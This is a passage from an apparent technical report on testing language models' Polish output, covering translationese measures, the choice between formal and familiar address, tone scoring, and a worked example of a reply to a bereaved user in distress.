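The classifier flagged 60.2 per cent of Gemini's German texts and 37.6 per cent of Llama's, compared with 56.6 and 34.7 per cent in Spanish. It also flagged some of the models' English, so part of the German result has nothing to do with translation. Valentini and colleagues repeated the test on a cleaner set of speeches, all by confirmed native speakers. On that set, the classifier flagged little or none of the models' English, and the German rates were 18 to 26 points higher than the English ones. That difference is a better estimate of the effect specific to German than the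 original 60.2 per cent.

One of the checks failed in Spanish. Llama's English texts, after Google translated them, looked less translated than the texts Llama wrote directly in Spanish. The cause seems to be that Llama used the article *el* less than half as often as Gemini or human writers did. The classifier treats *el* as a sign of translation, so using it less often made the text look native. The 34.7 per cent for Llama's own Spanish may therefore be too low.

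The models' Greek and Pashto scored as less translated than their German and Spanish, although models have seen far less Greek and Pashto. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the Greek and Pashto training data contains fewer translations from English, that English distorts these languages less because their word order is freer, or that English patterns are harder to suppress in languages close to English. They tested none of these ideas. The comparison is also shaky, because each language had its own classifier with its own cutoff. The Pashto texts were Wikipedia articles instead of speeches, and some of the "native" ones may have been translations. Polish has more data than Greek and less than Spanish, but the amount of data did not predict the result, so it can't be used to estimate a figure for Polish.

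### Why native readers noticed less

Valentini and colleagues also asked native speakers to label 60 single sentences in German and 60 in Spanish as translated or not, and to give reasons for the ones they flagged. The sentences were mixed from the different sources and shown without context. The German annotator flagged none of Gemini's sentences, though the classifier had flagged 60.2 per cent of its German texts. The same annotator flagged 37.5 per cent of Llama's sentences, almost the same as the classifier's figure. The Spanish annotator flagged 28.6 per cent of each model's sentences.

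Part of the mismatch must come from the amount of text. Suppose that German originals contain *auch* 12 times in 2,000 words and translations only six times (invented numbers). That difference is clear over a whole text. In a 20-word sentence, the expected counts are 0.12 and 0.06, so most sentences contain no *auch* at all, and the annotator usually didn't have the classifier's strongest evidence.

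The annotators' reasons also support this. They mostly mentioned odd words or combinations of words, which models largely avoid. Gemini and Llama rarely overused *äußerst*, but their use of *auch* moved towards the rate in translations. Valentini and colleagues think that preference tuning has removed the faults people notice. This is plausible, since people who mark preferences, like the annotators, read one answer at a time and are unlikely to object to a slight shortage of *auch*.

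The sample was also tiny, probably only seven or eight sentences per group (37.5 per cent is three out of eight). If each Gemini sentence had a 60 per cent chance of being flagged, none of eight would be flagged only six or seven times in ten thousand, so luck alone is a poor explanation. But if the true rate were 25 per cent, this would happen one time in ten. The annotators had also written the paper, so they knew what it was about.

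The length of the text probably explains most of the gap. Guo and colleagues had the same difficulty collecting human ratings of naturalness, because their annotators found it hard to judge from individual texts. A direct test would show annotators the full texts and run the classifier on single sentences. If the two results moved closer together, length would be the reason. The classifier may instead be wrong about Gemini, whose German may differ from a native speaker's in ways unrelated to English. The English check makes this less likely but cannot rule out a pattern in machine-written text that appears only in German.

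### What parliamentary speeches can show about chat

The German, Spanish and Greek texts came from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings from 1996 to 2012. According to *On the Similarities Between Native, Non-native and Translated Texts* (2016), someone transcribes each speech, the speaker may make small edits, and native speakers of the other languages translate the result. The style is formal and uniform. *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese* (2015) calls Europarl a very problematic corpus, partly because it often lacks a record of a speech's original language.

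The originals therefore began as speech, while the translations were written from the start. If German speakers use *auch* more often in speech than in writing, some of the features the classifier treats as signs of translation may only be signs of writing. A model's imitation of a speech was also never spoken, so the classifier could label it as translated for that reason.

The result shows that models can shift the frequencies of common German words towards those found in translations even when nobody asks them to translate, but it does not establish that 60 per cent of chatbot replies in German read as translated. Chat replies are usually much shorter than 2,000 tokens, address one person and may consist mostly of a list. Because classifiers trained on one kind of text work badly on others, a tester would need to train a new one on native replies to everyday questions and on human translations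 of English replies to similar questions.

### Measuring distance from native writing

Guo and colleagues compare a collection of model texts with a collection of native texts on the same subjects, once for vocabulary and once for sentence structure, without using any translations.

For vocabulary, let *P* be the share of each word in the native texts, *Q* its share in the model's texts, and *M* the average of the two. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

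JSD = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

Suppose a language had only two words, *więc* and *zatem*, which both mean "so" or "therefore". If Poles used *więc* 80 per cent of the time and a model used it 50 per cent of the time, *M* would be 65 per cent for *więc* and 35 per cent for *zatem*. With logarithms to base 2, the first half of the formula comes to 0.039 and the second to 0.034, a total of 0.073, or 7.3 per cent. Identical word frequencies would give 0, and two vocabularies with no word in common would give 100 per cent.

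For structure, a parser turns each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on. Each word starts with its part of speech as a label. In each of two rounds, its label grows to include the labels of its neighbours in the tree, so that it comes to describe a small piece of sentence structure. The similarity *K* of two sentences is the number of pairs of words, one from each sentence, with matching labels, added up over the starting labels and both rounds and then scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The distance between the collections, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is then

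MMD² = average *K* (native with native) + average *K* (model with model) − 2 × average *K* (native with model)

If similarity is 0.50 among native sentences, 0.54 among the model's sentences, and 0.47 between the two groups, the distance is 0.50 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.47 = 0.10, or 10 per cent.

Even two groups of native texts differ somewhat, so the measures need a human baseline. Guo and colleagues compared separate sets of human-written Wikipedia summaries with each other, then with summaries by six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The results are in per cent:

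| Language | Vocabulary, human baseline | Vocabulary, models | Structure, human baseline | Structure, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.07 | 23.30–30.36 | 3.53 | 13.56–22.19 |
| French | 24.25 | 28.73–38.35 | 3.22 | 11.27–24.21 |
| Chinese | 25.91 | 33.29–41.00 | 2.93 | 10.32–23.33 |

In vocabulary, the best model almost matched people in English but was 4.5 points away in French and 7.4 in Chinese, as English-centred training should produce. The figures for structure are much weaker evidence, because the models were about as far from people in English as in the other two languages. Guo and colleagues also warn against comparing structure across languages, since the parser divides some languages more finely than others.

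Text can also be far from native Chinese without being closer to English. To find English influence, Guo and colleagues looked at particular patterns. The sequence "adjective, *and*, adjective" appeared 37 times in 40,000 sequences of native English, 4 times in native Chinese and 22 times in Llama 3.1's Chinese. Such counts are easier to interpret than the overall distance, and developers can use them to decide which patterns to look for.

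The vocabulary measure also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Raising it brought every model's Chinese vocabulary closer to native use, so a tester has to hold it constant. Polish inflection is a further complication, because *nauczycielka*, *nauczycielki* and *nauczycielce* are all forms of "teacher" but would count as three words. It would make sense to run the measure on dictionary forms as well. Like the classifier, the measure cannot be used to judge a single reply. Guo and colleagues used about 60,000 words for each vocabulary comparison and 3,000 sentences for structure.

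### The translationese index

A score for a single text is the aim of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*. They argue that translationese is a matter of degree, and that a translation can be idiomatic while an original can be clumsy. Their method compares two small language models:

1. A large model translates the same English passages twice, once with instructions to stay close to the wording and once with instructions to write idiomatically.
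2. One copy of a small model trains on the literal translations, and another copy on the idiomatic ones.
3. For a new translation *y* of an English text *x*, each copy computes how probable *y* is.

The index is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

index = log *P*literal(*y* | *x*) − log *P*idiomatic(*y* | *x*)

With invented probabilities for three openings of a letter to a teacher, and natural logarithms, it works like this:

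| Opening | Literal copy | Idiomatic copy | Ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mam nadzieję, że ta wiadomość zastanie Panią w dobrym zdrowiu.* | 20 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 20 | 3.0 |
| *Piszę w sprawie wypracowania syna.* | 2 in a billion | 8 in a billion | 0.25 | −1.4 |
| *Piszę w sprawie rozprawki syna.* | 0.2 in a billion | 0.8 in a billion | 0.25 | −1.4 |

The last two openings differ only in the word for the son's essay. *Rozprawka*, a type of school essay, is the rarer word, and both copies assign its sentence a tenth of the probability they assign the other. The ratio between the two copies' probabilities stays the same, so an unusual topic does not make a text look translated. A single model's probability would not distinguish a rare subject from an unnatural phrase.

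This cancelling makes the index more robust than an ordinary classifier. Liu and colleagues trained it on Chinese translations of *Oliver Twist* and tested it on other novels, news, blogs and magazines, some of them translated by a different model. It correctly distinguished literal from idiomatic translations in 90.5 to 95.2 per cent of cases, compared with 63.8 to 73.7 per cent for a support vector machine using linguistic features. The index's accuracy fell to 79.0 per cent on German translations and 82.3 per cent on French ones. All the figures for the index are slightly inflated, because Liu and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on each test set.

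The index was less reliable on ordinary machine translations, produced without instructions to be literal or idiomatic. Five annotators judged which text in each of 150 pairs read more like a translation. The index matched the majority 84.6 per cent of the time when all five agreed, but 57.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, when they split three to two. Often the two translations were awkward in different places, which a single number cannot represent well.

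The index can't yet score chat replies, because it needs an English source text and a Polish reply to a Polish question has none. The two copies could be trained on questions and answers instead, but Liu and colleagues did not try this. The training texts are a more serious weakness for Polish. If the large model's "idiomatic" Polish also includes the phrase about hoping the message finds the teacher in good health, both copies will learn it, and its presence will hardly change the index. Native speakers would need to write or correct the idiomatic half of the training texts.

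### Choosing between two phrasings

The most direct method compares the probabilities a model assigns to a translated phrasing and a native one. It requires pairs of sentences with the same meaning, native speakers to confirm which is better, and access to the model's probabilities. The result is the share of pairs in which the native phrasing has the higher probability.

Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, built 600 such items from film and television subtitles. An older translation program, OPUS-MT, supplied the translated versions, and native Swedish speakers wrote alternatives. For "Poor little thing", said to comfort someone, the program produced *Stackars lilla sak*, in which *sak* is a thing and never a person. The native version is *Din stackare*, roughly "you poor one". Since longer sentences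 are nearly always less probable, Kunz and colleagues compared the average per word:

MeanLP = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(word | the words before it)

where *n* is the number of words. They tested 16 models with up to 12 billion adjustable numbers. With only the Swedish sentences to compare, the native phrasing won in 46.0 to 58.3 per cent of cases, and nine models favoured the translated one more often than not. When the prompt asked for a translation and included the English sentence, but no earlier dialogue, the native phrasing won in only 32.2 to 48.7 per cent. Someone who writes to a chatbot in Polish is closer to the first situation.

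These percentages do not measure how often a model produces translationese. Kunz and colleagues chose sentences that the translation program had handled badly, and a model may assign a higher probability to *Stackars lilla sak* without ever writing it. The larger models generally did better, so today's leading ones may score higher. The test is also informative only when the translations are clearly worse than the native phrasing. In a second comparison, with GPT-5 as the translator, every model rated the native phrasing more probable less than half the time. But the annotators considered GPT-5's version just as acceptable in about 40 per cent of cases and better in another 6 per cent, so rating it more probable was often not a mistake.

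The choice of pairs can affect the result more than the choice of model. Kunz and colleagues also used pairs from a book on translated-sounding Swedish. A Llama model with extra Scandinavian training chose the idiomatic version in 49.0 per cent of all pairs, but in 81.3 per cent of the pairs of equal length in which annotators agreed that the idiomatic version was clearly better.

Rare words can distort the result as well. The Swedish counterpart of "a bone to pick with you" involves an unplucked goose, and a model may give that sentence a low probability just because the words are uncommon. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, corrected for this with a score called SLOR:

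SLOR = [log *p*(sentence) − log *p*(the same words by frequency alone)] / *n*

Nakai and colleagues' test has 5,583 sentence pairs in seven languages, none of them Slavic. In French, for example, the correct sentence is *Je joue du violoncelle* (literally "I play of the cello"), while the English pattern gives *Je joue le violoncelle*. The 39 models generally chose the wrong sentence more often in other languages than in English. To find out whether English in particular caused the errors or any foreign pattern would cause them, they also wrote Japanese sentences that follow German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese patterns. Models had more trouble rejecting the English patterns than the others, which is good evidence that English specifically interferes.

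Pairs like these cannot detect a shortage of *auch*, because a sentence may be equally good with or without it. Nakai and colleagues say that detecting statistical traces of translation requires other methods.

The closest Slavic test, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026), is in Ukrainian. It includes phrases copied from Russian, not English, but a Polish test would face the same difficulties. On those phrases, 19 models gave the standard form the higher total probability 77.3 per cent of the time, but only 64.9 per cent after a correction for length, so a report has to state which measure it used. In a few cases the models rated as more probable a phrase that the handbooks reject but most Ukrainians use. A Polish test that relied on handbooks alone could therefore penalise a model for using phrases that are common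 among Poles.

Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities, so testers can only ask them which of two sentences is better. When Babarytskyi and colleagues did this, ten of the 19 models gave the same letter for more than 95 per cent of pairs, whichever sentence it stood for. Testers can check for this by asking about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counting how often the model picks the same sentence. All ten models were fairly small or had no training in following instructions, so larger chatbots may do better, but the check takes only one more question per pair.

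### No test yet on Polish from language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of translationese in Polish that a language model wrote. The nearest study, by Reijnaers and Herrewijnen (2023), in *Machine-Translated Texts from English to Polish Show a Potential for Typological Explanations*, used advertisements for second-hand clothes. They trained classifiers to distinguish original Polish listings from English ones that Google had translated, with one group of features at a time. Chance was 50 per cent:

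| Feature | Correct |
|---|---|
| Freedom of word order | 64.5% |
| Adjective before or after the noun | 63.6% |
| Verb aspect (whether an action is complete) | 59.7% |
| Grammatical cases | 55.6% |
| Negation | 51.9% |

The scores are low partly because the listings are only a few words long. But the order of adjective and noun is a promising measure. Polish normally puts an adjective that names a type after the noun, as in *język obcy* ("foreign language"), while the English order gives *obcy język*. A tester could count phrases with the English order in a chatbot's replies and in replies written by native speakers.

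Wróbel (2025), in *Unsupervised Detection of LLM-Generated Polish Text Using Perplexity Difference*, compared how predictable a text was to two models, one of them from the Polish PLLuM family. The method identified machine-written Polish with 81.22 per cent accuracy. It resembles the translationese index but detects machine-written text rather than text that reads as translated. A model's Polish could show no trace of English and still be recognisably machine-written.

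A Polish classifier has to learn its weights from Polish text, because a tester can't borrow the signs of translation from German. A smaller vocabulary is a common sign of translationese, but *On translation universals in selected contemporary Polish literary translations*, a pilot study of fiction, found that the translated texts had a more varied vocabulary overall than the texts originally written in Polish.

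For its native text, such a test could use the answers people wrote for the Polish instruction corpus of Pęzik and colleagues, except those adapted from other sources. The chatbot would answer the same questions, and translators would put English answers to similar questions into Polish. If phrases like *obcy język* were about as common in the chatbot's replies as in the translations, and rare in the native answers, that would be direct evidence of interference in Polish chat.

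## Testing forms of address, politeness and tone

A reply with no trace of translation can still offend its reader by using the wrong form of address. *Chętnie Ci pomogę* ("I'll gladly help you") is appropriate for a friend, and *Chętnie Panu pomogę* for a man the speaker has never met. The right choice depends on who is talking to whom, so counting native and foreign patterns won't show which form a chatbot should have used.

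### How Polish speakers address each other

The familiar *ty* and the formal *Pan* and *Pani* take different verb forms. *Ty* goes with the second person singular, and speakers usually omit the pronoun because the verb ending makes it clear. *Pan* and *Pani* go with the third person singular, as if the speaker were talking about somebody else. A mixed group is *Państwo*, which takes a third-person plural verb, as in an example from polski.info, a site for learners: *Czy państwo mówią po polsku?* ("Do you speak Polish?"). In the past tense the verb also shows gender:

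| Addressee | "Have you read the letter?" | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| A male friend | Czytałeś list? | second person singular, masculine |
| A female friend | Czytałaś list? | second person singular, feminine |
| A man, formally | Czytał Pan list? | third person singular, masculine |
| A woman, formally | Czytała Pani list? | third person singular, feminine |
| A mixed group, formally | Czytali Państwo list? | third person plural |

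Rusiecki (2008), in *Appellatives and Verbal Forms of Address*, explains why speakers can drop *ty* but not *pan*. *Czy pan mnie rozumie?* means "Do you understand me?", but without *pan* it means "Does he understand me?"

Polish speakers choose what to call someone separately from the verb form. In Rusiecki's example *Basiu, napije się pani kawy?* ("Basia, will you have some coffee?"), the speaker uses a pet name for Barbara with a formal verb. *Pani Basiu* is a step more formal. Both use the vocative, the case for addressing someone, which turns *Basia* into *Basiu* and *pan profesor* into *Panie profesorze*. An app that pastes customers' names from a database into its greetings can easily get the case wrong. Because speakers don't have to name the other person at all, Rusiecki treats the verb form as primary, and a test of chatbots can do the same.

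Helmbrecht's *Datapoint Polish / Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns* lists *Pan* and *Pani* as the forms for adult strangers, and *ty* as the form for children and close relatives. *Has madam read Wilson (2016)?*, a linguistic analysis of the Polish forms, also describes *ty* as rude to an adult stranger in most situations, but reports that conventions have recently become more varied. In some companies, people use *ty* with a new colleague from the first introduction. Someone who misjudges the custom may seem rude or old-fashioned.

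In Polish, a chatbot also has to use masculine or feminine forms for itself. "I did it" is *zrobiłem* from a man and *zrobiłam* from a woman, and "ready" is *gotowy* or *gotowa* (Dawidek, 2026, *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*). Dawidek writes that models often mirror the user's forms or switch gender, but leaves systematic testing to another study.

### Where a model could learn the choice

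Because English has only one "you", preference tuning on English pairs does not directly teach a model whether to use *Pan* or *ty*. A model with little Polish alignment data probably learns this from the Polish text in its pretraining data or from Polish examples machine-translated from English.

Pretraining should teach a model a good deal about Polish forms of address. Letters that open with *Szanowny Panie* normally continue with *Pan*, and forum posts mostly use *ty*, so a model trained on enough of both should use the right verb endings and match the form to the kind of text. Pretraining offers less guidance on how the model should address its own users, because hardly any older Polish text shows how a machine that can discuss anything should address a stranger.

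A translation program has to choose a Polish form for every English "you", often from a single sentence that doesn't show which form is right. If it always chooses *ty*, thousands of translated examples will teach the model to use *ty* with everyone.

English training could also have an indirect effect, which makes it too strong to say that English data cannot influence the choice at all. It rewards a warm, chatty manner, and in Polish text that manner often goes with *ty*. A model might therefore become more familiar in Polish without ever seeing an example of the choice. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the three explanations predict different results:

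| Source of the choice | What a test should find |
|---|---|
| Native Polish text | The form follows the user's own form, the setting and the kind of text |
| A translator's default | Nearly everyone gets the same form, whatever the cues |
| English friendliness | Warmer replies contain more *ty*, even to users who write *Pan* |

Training on native Polish text would also teach a model habits that some speakers reject. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) lists several as exclusionary, including using the masculine *student* for someone who may be a woman and giving a woman a masculine title, as in *dyrektor Kwiatkowska* ("Director Kwiatkowska"). A model that learned forms of address from ordinary Polish text might use masculine verbs for users whose gender it doesn't know.

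### Honorifics in Hindi and Bengali

Hindi and Bengali make it easier to check whether models reproduce the habits of native text, because a writer has to choose a respectful or a plain form even to write "She is a doctor". In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined these forms in 10,000 Wikipedia articles per language, then had six models, all old by now and including GPT-4o, write short texts about similar subjects. The models either wrote directly in Hindi or Bengali, or wrote in English and then translated their own text.

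The respectful form appeared in 86.6 per cent of the Bengali Wikipedia articles and 77.9 per cent of the Hindi ones. Mukherjee and colleagues swap these figures when they discuss the models, but their separate results for men and women fit the version given here. When GPT-4o translated its own English into Hindi and was given the subject's name, it used respectful forms only 56.1 per cent of the time. This is well below both figures, so the shortfall exists whichever is correct, and it is what one would expect if writing in English first loses information about respect. The swap matters more for the paper's claim that most models are more respectful than Wikipedia in Bengali, because that comparison uses 77.9 per cent as the Bengali baseline.

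Native text was also a biased standard. Hindi Wikipedia used about 4.5 respectful forms for every plain one when the subject was a man, but only about 2.1 when the subject was a woman. A model that copied this text perfectly would reproduce that difference.

The study is indirect evidence for Polish. It examines the forms used for people a text describes rather than people it addresses. GPT-4o labelled the forms, and in a check of 100 articles per language, its labels matched those of native speakers 93 per cent of the time in Hindi and 85 per cent in Bengali.

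### A test for Polish

There seems to be no published test of how language models choose between *ty* and *Pan*. Basic figures are missing, such as how often a chatbot answers with *ty* when the user has written *Pan*, how often it changes form partway through a conversation, and how often it gets the user's gender wrong. A tester could obtain them with short Polish prompts that vary the relationship, the age of the people involved, the setting and the user's own form of address. Some made-up examples:

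| Prompt | Cue | Acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|
| *Czy mógłby mi Pan wyjaśnić, jak złożyć reklamację?* ("Could you explain to me how to make a complaint?") | The user writes *Pan* but does not reveal their own gender | Formal, with no word for "you" |
| *Zapomniałam hasła. Co mam zrobić?* ("I've forgotten my password. What should I do?") | A feminine verb, in a bank's app | *Pani*, or no word for "you" |
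| *Hej, pomożesz mi z matmą? Jutro mam kartkówkę.* ("Hey, will you help me with maths? I have a quiz tomorrow.") | A school pupil who uses *ty* | *ty* |
| *Napisz życzenia urodzinowe dla mojej szefowej. Jesteśmy na ty.* ("Write a birthday message for my boss. We're on first-name terms.") | A stated relationship | *ty* to the boss |

Several native speakers should decide which forms are acceptable before they see any replies, and where they disagree, the test should accept both forms. To find out which cue a model responds to, the tester changes one cue at a time, for example by having users of 16, 40 and 75 ask the same question about a password. The user's politeness can affect the quality of the answer as well as the form of address, so graders should mark the form of address separately from helpfulness. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) found that polite prompts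 raised the average quality of answers by up to 11 per cent, though the effect varied among English, Hindi and Spanish and among models.

Two rates summarize the results:

- form accuracy = replies with an acceptable form ÷ replies that address the user
- constancy = conversations with no unprompted change of form ÷ all conversations

The tester should also report how many replies avoid choosing a form of address. *Proszę kliknąć* ("please click", with an infinitive) is polite to anyone, but a chatbot that never addresses the user directly may sound like a public notice.

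Testing whether a model keeps using the right form of address takes longer conversations. If a model had a 3 per cent chance of slipping into the wrong form in each reply, independently of the others, about 26 per cent of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one slip. The test conversations should include likely causes of a slip, such as a long list of instructions or a request to draft a letter to someone else. They should also include a user who suggests *Możemy przejść na ty* ("We can switch to *ty*"), because a model that keeps using *Pan* after that is consistent but is using the wrong form.

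If a model's probabilities are available, a tester can also compare those it assigns to two versions of the same reply. *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (2019) describes such pairs for translation into Russian. The researchers switched the formality of a correct translation by changing its pronouns and verbs, so that only the earlier sentences showed which version fitted. They removed examples containing words such as "officer" or "honey", where the relationship allowed only one form. A Polish test of whether a model keeps to one form of address could also leave out such examples, but a test of whether it picks the right form in its first reply would need them. Making the pairs would take more work in Polish, because the formal version also requires a choice of gender. *Wyślij* ("send", familiar) becomes *Niech Pan wyśle* to a man and *Niech Pani wyśle* to a woman.

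### Checking verb endings by rule

Checking verb endings in thousands of replies by hand is slow, and language models are unreliable at it. In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested car assistants in Korean, which marks the speaker's relationship to the listener mainly at the end of the sentence. They used three speech levels: the casual *hae*, the everyday polite *haeyo* and the formal *hapsyo*. People and eight language models judged whether every sentence in a set of sample replies was at the required level. The models agreed with the human labels only 69 per cent of the time on average, and often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*.

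The researchers then added a simple rule. A language model split each reply into sentences, and a program then failed the reply if any ending clearly belonged to the wrong level. Only replies that passed this check went on to a model judge. Average agreement with the human labels rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and the largest gain was on the formal level:

| Level | Model alone | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
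| *hae* | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| *haeyo* | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| *hapsyo* | 0.56 | 0.97 |

These figures come from about 250 labelled replies, only 54 of them for *hapsyo*. The rule also suits this task unusually well, because the judges were instructed to fail a reply for a single wrong sentence, and the program checks for the same thing. The improvement shows that rules can be used to identify a speech level, but not to determine which level a driver would want.

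Jeong and colleagues used this method to test how well 11 models kept to a speech level they had been told to use. On average, the models succeeded 85 per cent of the time with *hae*, 65 per cent with *hapsyo* and 47 per cent with *haeyo*. (These averages are calculated from the individual models' scores. The paper prints higher averages, which don't match those scores.) More native-language text in training may not be enough to fix this. On *haeyo*, the five models from Korean companies averaged 27 per cent and the other six averaged 64 per cent. The Korean models presumably saw a larger share of Korean in training, but the 11 models also differ in size and in how well they follow instructions, so this is weak evidence about pretraining.

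Jeong and colleagues warn that their rule won't transfer to languages that mark politeness differently. Polish is one of them, since the signs can appear anywhere in a sentence. A program for Polish could still look for these:

| Sign | Usual meaning | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| *Ci*, *Twój*, *wyślij*, verbs in *-sz* | *ty* | *ci* can also mean "these" |
| *Pan* or *Pani* with a third-person verb | Formal address | *ten pan* means "this gentleman", who may be someone else |
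| *proszę* with an infinitive | No choice between *ty* and *Pan* | Counting it as formal would inflate the score |
| *zrobiłem*, *zrobiłam* | The speaker's gender | In a draft letter, the speaker is the user |

The program also has to separate the chatbot's own sentences from other text in the reply, such as a draft message. In the earlier example of the late essay, the chatbot addresses the parent and the draft addresses the teacher, so a reply may correctly contain both *ty* and *Pani*. It makes sense to use rules for the clear cases and have people read the rest.

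### Scoring tone separately

A chatbot can open with *Świetne pytanie, Panie Janie!* ("Great question, Mr Jan!"), where the address and the vocative are correct but the enthusiasm is out of place. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory (1987) helps to describe this mistake. It distinguishes two strategies that people use to protect each other's feelings. Positive politeness builds rapport, for instance through compliments ("Great question!") and expressions of interest. Negative politeness reduces the imposition on the other person, for instance through hedging and indirect requests ("I was wondering whether you could").

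Asking people which reply they prefer may not reveal excessive politeness, because readers can like a reply whose politeness differs from their own. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025), people and three models gave English feedback on performances of varying quality. The models used negative politeness more than people did, even where people preferred to build rapport. Raters still chose the models' replies over the human ones in 66 per cent of trials.

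Graders should score enthusiasm, praise, apology and sympathy separately, each as too little, about right or too much. A scale from bad to good would not show whether a reply had too much or too little of each, and translated chatbot manners are more likely to be excessive than cold. MENLO, a multilingual dataset of native speakers' ratings, also has a separate rating for tone. For comparison, the tester needs native speakers' own replies to the same messages and the same model's replies in English. If the model praises every question in both languages, the habit has carried over, but if it does so only in Polish, the habit has another cause.

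Address needs a different kind of score, and counting errors suits it better than averaging ratings. *Has madam read Wilson (2016)?* argues that a suitable form adds nothing to the message and merely meets the listener's expectation. Raters are therefore unlikely to give credit for a correct *Pan*, although they may object to a wrong *ty*.

An experiment with Japanese emails shows how little an average can reveal. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from an American employee to a supervisor, using three prompts. The first simply asked for a translation. The second specified a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite tone, and the third added rules of Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native speakers then rated how appropriate each version was on a seven-point scale:

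| Prompt | How the email names the supervisor | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Translate only | First name with a general honorific | 5.52 |
| Japanese supervisor | Family name with a general honorific | 5.72 |
| Etiquette rules | Family name with job title | 5.83 |

The plain translation used the first name, an obvious mistake because Japanese etiquette calls for the family name and job title, but it scored only 0.31 points below the best version. The versions also differed in other ways, such as how they apologized, so it is unclear how much the first name alone lowered the score. The difference between the second and third prompts was so small that it could be due to chance. The study had no emails by Japanese writers for comparison, so we can't tell how close 5.83 is to the score a native speaker would get.

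Tenzer and colleagues also distinguish endorsing a value from phrasing a message suitably. A model may agree in a questionnaire that hierarchy matters and still write a blunt email to a manager. They base this distinction on earlier research, since their own experiment tested only phrasing. Similarly, a model could correctly explain in Polish that one should address an elderly stranger as *Pan*, and then write *Chętnie Ci pomogę* to a man who has just given his age as 78. Testers therefore have to examine the messages a model writes as well as its answers to questions about etiquette.

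### A reply to someone in distress

All these choices matter most when the user is vulnerable. In this made-up example, a man writes to a chatbot:

*Od śmierci żony nie daję sobie rady. Zostałem sam i nie widzę już sensu. Przepraszam, że zawracam Panu głowę.*

In English, this is "I haven't been coping since my wife died. I've been left on my own and I don't see the point any more. I'm sorry to bother you." The chatbot's reply follows an English support script:

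| Reply | Word for word | English script |
|---|---|---|
| Bardzo mi przykro, że przez to przechodzisz. | very to-me sorry that through this you-go | I'm so sorry you're going through this. |
| Dziękuję, że podzieliłeś/aś się tym ze mną. | I-thank that you-shared this with me | Thank you for sharing this with me. |
| Twoje uczucia są ważne. | your feelings are important | Your feelings are valid. |
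| Nie jesteś sam. | not you-are alone | You are not alone. |
| Zadzwoń lub wyślij SMS pod numer 988. | call or send text under number 988 | Call or text 988. |

The man wrote *Panu*, a form of *Pan*, but the reply uses *ty* throughout. The reply also includes both masculine and feminine endings in *Podzieliłeś/aś*, although the man had used the masculine form *Zostałem*. *Podzielił się Pan* would have been correct in both form of address and gender.

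The wording also causes problems. "Valid" in the English script means that the feelings are understandable, but *ważne* means "important", or "valid" in the sense of a ticket that has not expired, so the intended reassurance is lost. *Nie jesteś sam* ("you are not alone") is a normal Polish sentence, but it contradicts a widower who has just written *Zostałem sam*, "I've been left on my own".

Replacing *ty* with "we" could make things worse. Rusiecki cites *Jak się dziś czujemy, pani Krystyno?* ("How are we feeling today, Mrs Krystyna?") as an example of how doctors and nurses talk to patients, and notes that some people find it patronizing. A literal Polish translation of "Let's take a deep breath together" could also sound patronizing.

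The most dangerous fault is the telephone number, because 988 is the United States crisis line and is no use to someone calling from Poland. But a user who writes in Polish may be in Chicago and need 988. If the location is unclear, the model should ask, or state which country each number is for. A Polish number can also be wrong if, for example, the line serves only children or closes at night. Testers should confirm each number with the service that runs it, along with its opening hours and whether someone answers in Polish.

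For a man in Poland, a better reply might begin:

*Bardzo Panu współczuję. Wcale mi Pan nie zawraca głowy. Czy myśli Pan o odebraniu sobie życia? Jeśli jest Pan w niebezpieczeństwie, proszę od razu zadzwonić pod numer 112.*

This means "I'm very sorry for your loss. You're not bothering me at all. Are you thinking of taking your own life? If you are in danger, please call 112 right away." The reply keeps the form of address the man used, answers his apology and avoids stock phrases. It gives 112, the emergency number throughout the European Union, and should go on to give a Polish crisis line that the developer has checked. People who work on Polish crisis lines should review such replies, because a native speaker can judge whether a sentence sounds natural but not necessarily whether it is safe for someone at risk.

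*Pan* would not suit every user in distress. It could sound cold to a 15-year-old who writes *pomóż mi, nie mam już siły* ("help me, I can't go on"), and *ty* would be the natural choice. The test therefore needs both users, and separate scores for address, wording, sympathy and the helpline. The scripted reply would pass a test of refusals because it is in Polish and contains no harmful instructions, and a single tone score could miss the wrong helpline number.

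## Testing judgements about local norms and values

A chatbot can address a Polish user correctly, in natural Polish, and then give advice that hardly anyone in Poland would follow. Researchers usually look for this fault with quizzes about a culture or with opinion polls, but neither shows directly whether the advice is any good. Knowing facts about a culture, predicting what its members think and judging a case in a way they find acceptable are separate abilities:

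| Ability | Made-up question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | For whom do Poles leave an empty place at the Christmas Eve table? | An unexpected guest |
| Predicting | What share of Poles support civil partnerships for same-sex couples? | A figure close to a recent poll |
| Judging | My son wants to bring his boyfriend to Christmas Eve supper, and my father says he won't come if he does. What should I do? | Advice that Poles with different views find acceptable |

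A model could correctly state the custom and the percentage and still tell the parent to "set boundaries" with the grandfather, as an American advice column might. Another could give kind, workable advice without knowing either fact.

### Quizzes about Polish culture

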